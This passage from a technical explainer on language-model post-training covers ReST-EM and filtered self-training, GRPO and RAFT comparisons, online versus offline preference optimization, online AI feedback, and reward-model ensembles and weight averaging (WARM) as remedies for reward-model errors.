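- **E-step:** Keep the policy fixed and choose the best $q$, which is $q(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,P(O=1 \mid x,y)$. The bound now equals the true log-probability.
- **M-step:** Keep $q$ fixed and change the policy. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and minimizing it means maximizing $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. This is SFT on answers drawn from $q$. (Imitating best-of-N samples minimizes KL in the same direction, known as forward KL.)

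Neither step can lower the bound, so if both are exact, the probability of success never falls. When the success probability is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, the E-step gives the same formula as the optimal RLHF policy. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ is the policy's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. For the train question, $q$ is 57% A and 43% B.

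In practice, each round of ReST-EM works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 32 solutions to each maths problem, or 64 to each coding problem.
2. A checker compares the final answer with the known one, or runs tests on the code. It keeps up to 10 correct solutions per problem.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on these solutions, and the result becomes the policy for the next round.

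Singh and colleagues didn't use a rising threshold, because with rewards of 0 and 1, any threshold between them keeps the same solutions. They also left out the human-written solutions. ReST continues training from the last policy. Restarting from the pretrained model instead gave about the same results on the training task, but much better results on a coding test the model hadn't trained for.

The cap of 10 stops easy problems from dominating the data. In the derivation, every problem counts equally. Without the cap, a problem that the policy solved 30 times out of 32 would count 15 times as much as one it solved twice. The cap reduces this to five times.

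ReST-EM has several close relatives. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) came first, in 2022, followed in 2023 by rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT).

| Method | Answers sampled per prompt | Model fine-tuned in each round | Rounds of sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, without random sampling | Pretrained model | Several |
| RFT | Many | n/a | One |
| RAFT | Several, for a small batch of prompts | Current policy | Many |
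| ReST | 25 to 1,000 | Latest policy | One or two |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Pretrained model | Up to three |

### Results on maths and code

Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set and the 2,342 introductory coding problems in APPS. Test accuracy on MATH rose by 5.9 points for the small model and 6.3 for the large one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Both models improved more than they did from fine-tuning on human-written solutions, especially the large one.

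Later rounds added little. The large model scored 41.0% on MATH after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so sampling from an improved policy seems to have helped slightly. On APPS, most of the gain came from the first round, and the second made test results worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which points to overfitting. APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH.

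Differences of about a point may also be noise. Training on 4,000 MATH questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources for enough repeat runs to measure the variation.

ReST-EM had an advantage in the main comparison with human data, because it had several solutions per problem and the human data usually had one. Singh and colleagues therefore took about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once, and trained on either one human solution or one randomly chosen model solution for each. The model's solutions still gave better results, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would write. This test leaves out the remaining third of the questions, which had only human solutions.

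The small PaLM 2 model improved even more when trained on the large model's solutions than on its own. This fits Sharma and colleagues' results with stronger teacher models.

Training on one task didn't noticeably damage the model's other abilities. Models trained on MATH improved on GSM8K, and there was no major loss on any of the 23 varied tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. On the 2023 Hungarian high school maths final, which the researchers graded by hand, the large model trained on MATH did better than every other model in the comparison except GPT-4.

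### What the filter leaves out

A model can only imitate correct solutions that it produces. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 32 attempts have a 27% chance of including a correct solution. At 0.1%, the chance is 3%. Accordingly, ReST-EM's gains were largest on problems the pretrained model already solved 25% to 75% of the time.

Translation has a similar problem, because a single threshold can exclude every translation of a hard sentence. Gulcehre and colleagues instead kept the best-scoring percentage of translations for each sentence, but the results were about the same. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Re-ReST* that good samples are also hard to obtain for language agents, which act through a series of steps, and add a reflection stage to self-training. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) varies the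 number of samples from prompt to prompt.

STaR deals with unsolved problems by giving the model the correct answer and asking for the working. When Singh and colleagues tried this, it produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Ordinary sampling can produce such solutions too. A model might calculate that a train journey takes 2.75 hours and then convert this to 2 hours 35 minutes. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel out, so the checker accepts the solution and the model learns to imitate the faulty working.

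Filtering also discards whatever the model could have learned from its mistakes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training models on MATH with on-policy answers, using either only the correct ones or only the wrong ones. They reported pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts.

Learning only from correct answers improved the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model from Alibaba. Pass@1 measures accuracy with a single attempt. With more than eight attempts, however, the model did worse than before training. Learning only from wrong answers improved pass@1 by a similar amount and preserved or improved the results with up to 256 attempts. Qwen3-4B scored 94.0% on MATH after learning only from wrong answers, but didn't improve after learning only from correct ones.

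Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how each update changes the probabilities of the model's answers. Rewarding a correct answer lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including other correct ones. Penalizing a wrong answer shifts probability to the alternatives, mostly to those that were already likely. For the train question, rewarding A would make B less likely, but penalizing C would mainly make A and B more likely. Penalizing wrong answers only works if the model's other likely answers are good.

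*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that near misses are the most useful wrong examples, and that during a critical phase of training, an extra wrong example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra correct one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

Imitating wrong solutions can even help. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 19,000 reasoning traces with wrong final answers beat its standard instruction-tuned version by about 32 points on a maths competition. It scored 5% to 10% below a model trained on traces with correct answers. The traces came from a strong teacher, DeepSeek's R1 model, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve by training on its own mistakes. Google DeepMind researchers also used failed solutions to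 train verifiers, which a later section covers.

### Filtered self-training against online reinforcement learning

Much of the recent work on verifiable rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online algorithm from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four attempts at the train question gave A, A, B and C, the three correct answers (A, A and B) would each get +0.58 and C would get −1.73. A group provides no learning signal if its answers are all correct or all wrong.

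*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with RAFT on about 860,000 maths problems. RAFT samples new answers at every iteration and keeps only the correct ones. The paper's RAFT++ variant adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping. The figures are average accuracy on three maths benchmarks.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
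|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | n/a | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ finished less than a point behind GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first, but its answers quickly became less varied, and its progress slowed after about 100 iterations. GRPO's answers stayed more varied, and it eventually overtook RAFT++.

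Xiong and colleagues also found that REINFORCE improved substantially when they removed prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong. GRPO ignores those prompts automatically, and they concluded that this accounts for most of its advantage over REINFORCE. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' success in training on wrong answers alone. One possible reason is that Xiong and colleagues' problems included olympiad questions, for which a model may have no good alternative answer to shift probability towards.

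A more recent experiment found a much bigger gap. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and with RFT on at most 100 artificial counting problems. RFT sampled 192 solutions per problem from the starting model and trained on the correct ones. Both methods used the same checker, and each was run with three random seeds. Chaudhry tuned RFT over 27 runs but used an existing recipe for GRPO without tuning it.

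GRPO beat RFT by 8.4 to 10.9 points, depending on the set of problems. Most of its improvement over the starting model on mixed-difficulty problems came from the hard ones, where accuracy rose from 29% to 58%. RFT didn't raise accuracy on those problems. Hard problems made up about a third of RFT's mixed training set but provided only 595 of its 7,961 correct solutions. Chaudhry didn't limit the number of solutions per problem as ReST-EM does, and notes that a limit might have narrowed the gap.

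Chaudhry also tried three rounds of RFT, each sampling from the latest model. This recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap, or about 30%, although re-evaluating a model on a different computer could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times. The two comparisons are compatible because filtered self-training nearly matched GRPO when it sampled constantly from a large pool of problems, but did much worse with few problems and few refreshes. ReST and ReST-EM refresh rarely by design, because sampling in large batches makes them simple to run.

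*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) combines ReST with GRPO for coding. It selects high-scoring solutions as ReST does, but instead of training the model to imitate them, it provides their opening lines and uses GRPO to train the model on the new endings it writes. On a hard problem, starting partway through a good solution makes another success more likely. The paper reports better results than GRPO alone on several coding benchmarks.

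Online reinforcement learning may not teach a model to solve many new problems either. On 100 of Chaudhry's test problems, the starting model solved 98% within 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, although the starting model's 98% score left almost no new problems to solve. Singh and colleagues' large model improved on pass@k at every $k$ they tested, but usually most for a single attempt. They acknowledge that ReST-EM may not raise a model's single-attempt accuracy to the level it can reach with many attempts.

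## Does training on fresh samples beat training on a fixed dataset?

In the maths experiments, filtered self-training came close to online reinforcement learning when it sampled new answers constantly, but a checker could mark each of those answers. Online preference methods usually rely instead on a preference model trained on the same comparisons that an offline method like DPO uses directly. It isn't obvious why new answers labelled by that model should improve the policy more than the original comparisons do.

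In May 2024, a Google DeepMind group that had already compared offline losses in the GPO paper compared online with offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Online training did better on all four of their tasks. They tested five possible explanations, but none fully accounted for the gap.

### Two policies, one set of comparisons

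The tasks were Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. For each task, an 11-billion-parameter T5 preference model was trained on the human labels and then used to relabel the same pairs. This "gold" model's preferences were treated as the truth, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

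The offline policy trained directly on the gold-labelled pairs. For the online policy, the researchers first fitted a smaller "proxy" preference model to those pairs. The policy then generated two new answers to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the policy trained on that preference. Each policy and proxy had 770 million parameters. Both policies started from the same SFT model and used IPO's loss, which Calandriello and colleagues had shown works with pairs from any source.

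The gold model compared each finished policy with a baseline policy on 2,048 prompts. The baseline was trained online against the gold model itself, so its training used information that the other policies' training lacked.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the SFT model by plotting win rate against KL divergence for many checkpoints and comparing the whole curves. Too much optimization makes answers worse, so comparing two arbitrary checkpoints might only show that one was over-optimized. The offline curve pooled runs with different learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths. The online runs used one group of settings, which earlier work had tuned on summarization.

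Both curves rose and then fell on every task, but the online curve was generally higher at the same KL divergence and had a higher peak. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two tasks.

### Is the online data just more varied or better?

An online run collects answers from a policy that keeps changing, so its data might cover a wider range of answers than a fixed dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels. Training offline on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run. They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline again. This kept the coverage identical, but the policy was no longer training on answers like those it would have generated at that point.

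Shuffling removed most of the advantage. On three tasks, the shuffled data was little better than the original dataset. Chatbot Arena was probably an exception, because the shuffled data came close to the online result there. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers can come from a slightly outdated policy.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the original answers were too poor to learn from. They had the finished online policy write both answers in every pair and the gold model label them. A new policy trained offline on this much better data improved only slightly on the SFT model. In theory, IPO's best policy should improve on whichever policy wrote the dataset, but the proof assumes that the dataset's policy could write any possible answer. A highly trained policy writes a narrow range of answers, and an SFT model may rarely write anything like them.

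Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked much better. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a dataset that paired SFT answers with answers from an online policy after 800 steps clearly beat one that paired 800-step answers with 4,000-step answers. A policy seems to learn more from comparisons that include answers like those it currently writes. But the SFT pairs did not consistently beat the original dataset, whose answers the SFT model had already learned to imitate.

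### Does the loss or the model's size explain it?

IPO's loss is contrastive: it raises the probability of one answer relative to another. Tang and colleagues replaced it with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three tasks they reported, but there was little difference on the third, Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, offline training on the shuffled online data matched the online run. Coverage therefore explains much more of the gap for imitation than for IPO.

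They also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy. The best offline policies moved closer to the best online ones as size increased, but only slowly. Shuffled online data closed the gap faster on two of three tasks. The largest policy was only about 14 times the size of the smallest, too narrow a range to tell whether the gap would eventually disappear.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

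The remaining explanation was that offline policies are inaccurate at ranking pairs of answers. A policy trained with IPO or DPO can act as a classifier that picks whichever of two answers has risen more in probability since SFT. Proxy preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size, reaching 70% to 90% on their training data, compared with about 70% at best for offline policies. If inaccurate ranking were holding back the offline policies, the ones that ranked pairs more accurately should also have written better answers.

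Among offline policies, accuracy at ranking the dataset's pairs had almost no correlation with the quality of the answers they wrote. Online policies wrote better answers but ranked slightly below 50% of the pairs correctly, no better than guessing.

The train question shows how the two skills can separate. Suppose the dataset has one pair, in which B (the correct answer with working) beats C (the long, wrong one). Here are two policies that training might produce:

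| Answer | SFT model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, brief | 40% | 6.9% | 30% |
| B: correct, with working | 30% | 3% | 60% |
| C: long and wrong | 10% | 0.1% | 2% |
| D: "I'm not sure." | 20% | 90% | 8% |

Policy 1 makes B ten times less likely and C a hundred times less likely. Policy 2 makes B twice as likely and C five times less likely. Both raise the probability of B relative to C by a factor of ten, so both rank the pair correctly and have the same DPO or IPO loss. But Policy 1 outputs D, "I'm not sure," nine times out of ten. The pair contains no information about D, so the loss doesn't penalize this. An online run would soon sample D, and a reasonable labeller would prefer either correct answer to it.

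In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the probability of the dataset's preferred answers fell during every kind of training, and it fell most in the offline runs. That isn't necessarily harmful, since a policy may be moving towards answers better than any in the dataset. But it means offline training was not simply making good answers more likely. Online policies probably rank the dataset's pairs badly because they are never trained on them. Once an online policy learns to separate two of its typical answers, it starts producing different ones.

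### Online AI feedback

Three months earlier, another group at Google DeepMind had turned the same idea into a practical method. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used a language model to label each new pair, with no reward model. Their method, online AI feedback (OAIF), repeats three steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to a prompt.
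2. A language model picks the better one, using a labelling prompt from the RLAIF paper and reading the pair in both orders.
3. The policy takes one training step on the pair with an ordinary DPO, IPO or normalized SLiC loss.

The policy was PaLM 2 Extra-Small and the labeller was PaLM 2 Large. Human raters compared the results with offline policies trained on existing human labels:

| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Quality out of 5 (online, offline) |
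|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95, 3.46 |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84, 2.93 |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85, 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08, 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41, 3.57 |

These percentages could come from as few as 54 to 99 comparisons, but the results are too lopsided to be due to chance. For IPO, 54 comparisons would mean 35 wins, 17 ties and 2 losses. In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, RLHF 6% and RLAIF 3%, and the rest were ties. Online DPO's answers were much longer than the others, but raters still scored them higher among answers of similar length.

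In the comparison with offline DPO, OAIF has both fresh answers and a different labeller. Guo and colleagues' tests with smaller labellers help separate the effects of the two. The table gives online DPO's win rates on summaries, with Gemini Pro as the judge.

| Labeller | Against SFT | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 82.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
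| PaLM 2 Small | 86.9% | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 95.2% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With the smallest labeller, online DPO did worse than offline DPO. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring online DPO 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46. Fresh samples evidently don't make up for poor labels. Sharma and colleagues traced gains from AI feedback to the strength of the labelling model, which clearly explains much of OAIF's lead too.

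Labeller size had mattered much less in Lee and colleagues' RLAIF experiments. OAIF may be more sensitive because it has no reward model to average out random errors. Guo and colleagues also tried online DPO with RLAIF's reward model as the labeller. This beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons against OAIF with PaLM 2 Large.

### Changing behaviour by editing the prompt

Because OAIF has no reward model to refit, a developer can change what it rewards by editing the labeller's instructions and retraining the policy. Guo and colleagues trained three policies on the helpfulness task, asking the labeller to prefer answers that were helpful, "helpful and short" or "helpful and very short". Their answers averaged about 120, 90 and 40 tokens, respectively.

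Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 as the answers got shorter, though even the shortest scored slightly above the SFT model's 3.19. Length is easy for a labeller to judge, so this experiment provides less evidence about whether an edited prompt could control something like impartiality.

A pairwise label also doesn't record how much better one answer is than the other. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the labeller give numerical scores and used them to weight supervised fine-tuning on the policy's new answers. They report that the scores agreed with people more than pairwise labels did, and that the method did better than OAIF when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

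### Objections to the comparison

Tang and colleagues' gold judge is a model, so a policy could score well by learning its quirks. But both policies could learn them, the offline one directly from gold labels and the online one indirectly through the proxy. Guo and colleagues' human raters also preferred the results of online training, subject to the reservation about labellers above. A more serious limitation is that Tang and colleagues used only prompts from the training data, so their results don't show whether the gap holds for new prompts.

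Equal KL divergence is one possible budget for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure what developers spend on training. A policy can drift far from its starting point in a cheap run or stay close to it in an expensive one. But the choice of budget can't explain why the online policies had higher peaks, because those comparisons used the KL divergence at which each method performed best.

Compute is a stronger objection, and Tang and colleagues deliberately left it out of the comparison. Unlike the offline run, a standard online run required training the proxy and then generating and labeling 128,000 pairs, over 4,000 steps with 32 prompts each.

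Both sides of that comparison used the same number of labels from the original source, but that isn't true of OAIF. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or roughly 256,000 labelled samples, to visibly change a policy's behaviour. At Lee and colleagues' estimated prices for summaries, labelling that many pairs would cost about \$15,000 with AI and \$170,000 with people.

### How fresh do the samples need to be?

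The strongest independent evidence comes from researchers at Meta and New York University. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest parameters to the model generating the answers. Offline DPO used answers from the starting model throughout, online DPO updated the generating model after every training step, and semi-online DPO covered everything in between.

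The researchers scored responses the same way however often the model generating them changed, so better labels can't explain the differences. They used a checker for maths and a fixed reward model for general instructions, and trained separate policies for the two kinds of task.

| Training | Writer updated | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | n/a | 47.4% | 27.3% |
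| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | n/a |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | n/a | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

(GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length.)

In maths, updating the model that generates answers every 100 steps closed the five-point gap between offline and online DPO. On general instructions, updating it every 10 steps closed 28 points of a 30-point gap. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffling the training data a little does not hurt performance. Less frequent updates also make online training less demanding, because many machines can generate answers in parallel between updates without waiting for the trainer.

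On general instructions, however, updating every 100 steps made training too unstable. The 30-point gap may also partly reflect reward hacking, since the reward model gave higher scores to long answers and answers grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to reduce this effect. Online DPO on general instructions alone also cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both kinds of task brought it to 57.3%.

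### Does online training need more labels?

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same number of labels. It addresses the cost of human feedback directly, though it is another Google DeepMind paper and so isn't independent. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, simulated the people choosing between answers.

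This paper uses "offline" differently. The researchers collected all the labels on the starting model's answers and fitted a reward model, but the policy still wrote new answers during reinforcement learning, so the comparison covers fresh labels as well as fresh answers. The online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.

The most efficient version also picked which answers to show the simulated person. It generated 16 answers to each prompt, used 100 small networks to estimate the outcome of every possible pair, and chose the pair for which their estimates differed most. For a question about whether a sentence was positive or negative, for example, it would pick "positive" and "neutral" instead of two ways of saying "positive". With fewer than 20,000 choices from the simulated person, this version matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

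Asghari and colleagues project that the advantage would reach a factor of 1,000 at a million choices. They get this figure by extrapolating the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data. The tenfold result is much better supported, although the same simulator was used to label the data and evaluate the policies. The simulator also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which real people may not.

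Earlier online training algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal, which slightly encourages the policy to keep writing the answers it has sampled. They also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, which improved on offline RLHF but fell well short of their online method. OAIF also works without a reward model, but its labeller can judge every new pair, so getting the most out of each label matters less.

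### Where could the improvement come from?

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling more answers from the policy doesn't add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compared several explanations for why online training helps anyway. They found the most support for the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under that rule. Offline training has to find a good policy among all those that fit the comparisons, including ones like Policy 1 in the example above.

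On this account, the gap should shrink when judging is no easier than writing. The gap also depends on what the policy can represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO both reach the optimal policy in an idealized setting where the models can represent it. If the policy model can't, RLHF still finds the best policy available to it, while DPO may not, and making DPO online doesn't fix this. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead emphasizes that training on a fixed dataset leaves no way to collect informative new answers. It gives an online sampling scheme and proves a limit on how far the scheme falls short of the best policy in total.

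Zhang used controlled experiments to estimate how much of the gap a developer can close without new samples. A gold reward model labelled Anthropic's dialogue data, which was used to train Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters. In iterative DPO, a preference model labels the policy's new answers over three rounds, whereas DP3O uses a preference model only to soften the labels on the original pairs. The table shows results when noise flips some of the labels. Each figure is the average of the win rate against the starting model and the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers.

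| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

Without added noise, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Closing the other half seems to require new answers. This result is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that a policy's own ranking accuracy didn't predict the quality of its answers, because Zhang used a separate judge to correct the policy's training labels. In a related test, a policy trained with DPO could memorize randomly flipped labels, while a preference model built on the same network could not, so the separate model seems less likely to fit noise.

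With 45% of the labels flipped, the preference model had little to learn from, and iterative DPO became much worse than offline DPO. In each round, the preference model chooses the best and worst of several new answers, and the policy then trains on those choices as if they were certain. By the third round, the policy won only 17% of comparisons with its starting model.

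## Does averaging model weights reduce reward hacking?

The KL penalty limits the damage from a reward model's errors but doesn't correct them. A traditional remedy is to train several models and combine them, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Google researchers combined the scores of several reward models, then the reward models' weights, and finally the weights of the policies.

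### Reward models that agree only on familiar answers

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when fine-tuned on the same data. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per size for each task. The tasks were Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, and summaries that had to be factually consistent with their source.

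The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, they matched an average of 71.4% of human choices between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models' scores for new answers differed much more. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 sampled summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also gave the winner a much lower score than the model that had picked it, so they probably weren't just choosing between about equally good summaries. Models from the same pretraining run gave the winner higher scores, which suggests that they shared some errors with the model that picked it. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's answers increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

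Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five reward models at a time into an ensemble, which scores an answer by the mean or median of its members' scores, or by a more cautious rule that marks down answers on which they disagree. (Bradley-Terry scores can shift by a different constant in each model, which would make a median meaningless, so they added a small penalty to keep the scores centred on zero.)

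In the train example, suppose three reward models score C, the long wrong answer, at 3, 1 and 0.5, and match on every other answer. Their mean score for C is 1.5, below B's 2. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under the mean score would give C 11% of the time, compared with 36% under the first model alone.

With best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model produced a win rate of 85.3% against the SFT model. An ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. With reinforcement learning, ensembles from different pretraining runs also gave the best trade-off between quality and KL divergence.

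These figures come from a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2 Large, which had not seen that data. Its ratings also favored ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more reward hacking in the reinforcement learning runs than the T5 model's had.

### Errors that every member shares

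Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific patterns that policies had learned from the ensembles. In helpful dialogue, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data were lists, but after training on the ensemble's scores, about half of the policy's answers were. The policy's summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the post. Policies trained for factual consistency instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and a summary that makes few claims is unlikely to contradict its source.

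Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so combining their scores didn't help. If all three reward models in the train example had scored C at about 3, the mean would also be about 3. Disagreement between members is a useful warning near the training data, but Eisenstein and colleagues argue that all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when they are far from that data.

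### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much memory and computation as one model every time it scores an answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merged the models into one instead. Their method, weight averaged reward models (WARM), has three steps:

1. Start $M$ reward models from the same pretrained language model. They can start from different checkpoints of a single SFT run.
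2. Fine-tune each one on the same preference data, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (how often training randomly switches off parts of the network).
3. Average each parameter over the $M$ models: $\phi_{\mathrm{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$.

The merged model takes no more compute or memory to run than any one of the originals. Training still takes $M$ runs, but a developer searching for a good learning rate may already have several trained models and would normally discard all but the best.

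It isn't obvious that this should work. Two neural networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them would then mix unrelated units. Models that start from the same pretrained weights avoid this problem because fine-tuning moves them only a short distance. Researchers have found that the models on a straight line between two such fine-tuned models usually perform well too, a property known as linear mode connectivity. Ramé and colleagues state it in terms of accuracy. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

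$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1 + \lambda\phi_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

If two reward models are 75% and 77% accurate, averaging their weights should give a model that is at least 76% accurate. This has been observed in trained networks but not proven, and it fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. Ramé and colleagues checked that it held for their reward models.

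WARM can only average models that share a pretraining run, and these are the most likely to share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles instead combined models from different pretraining runs. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that match up the internal units of unrelated networks before merging them. In *WARP* (2024), Ramé, Ferret and colleagues call such methods complex and less robust, and note that they usually need extra training.

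### What averaging does to mislabelled examples

When fine-tuned models have similar weights, a small change in the weights has a nearly linear effect on the score. The score from the averaged weights is therefore close to the average of the models' scores, and WARM behaves like an ensemble that takes less compute. On summaries from policies that hadn't written any of the training data, averaging the weights of two reward models gave almost the same accuracy as ensembling them. Both methods were more accurate than the individual models, but by less than a percentage point.

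Weight averaging and ensembling differ more when some labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which one layer detects features of an answer and the other sets how much each feature counts. Suppose feature $j$ appears in a fraction $p_j$ of training runs. In an ensemble of many models, its contribution is proportional to $p_j$. Averaging the weights scales both the feature's detector and the weight the next layer gives it by $p_j$, so its contribution is proportional to $p_j^2$.

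A useful feature that 90% of runs learn would have a weight of 0.9 in the ensemble and 0.81 in the averaged model. A quirk that 20% of runs learn while memorizing wrong labels would have weights of 0.2 and 0.04. The useful feature would count 4.5 times as much as the quirk in the ensemble and about 20 times as much in the averaged model. But a bias that every run learns has $p_j = 1$, so it keeps its full weight in the averaged model. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all rely on a summary's length. Averaging them with WARM would probably produce a model that relies on length too.

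To test the theory, they swapped 25% of the training labels. Averaging the weights of two models produced a model that reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than an ensemble of the same two, and was slightly more accurate on answers from new policies. Averaging didn't eliminate memorization, though. In the first pair the paper plots, every version still reproduced more than 40% of the swapped labels.

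Random swaps are also the kind of error that averaging handles best, but human mistakes tend to be systematic. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe tired labellers falling back on simple criteria such as length, bullet points or politeness. If many labellers favour bullet points, every training run can learn to favour them too.

### The summarization results

The main WARM experiments used Reddit summaries and the AI labelling method from the RLAIF paper, with a large PaLM model as the labeller. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned 10 small reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 comparisons between summaries from various other policies. They averaged the weights of the best six (WARM with $M = 6$) and compared the result with the best single reward models and with an ensemble of the best two.

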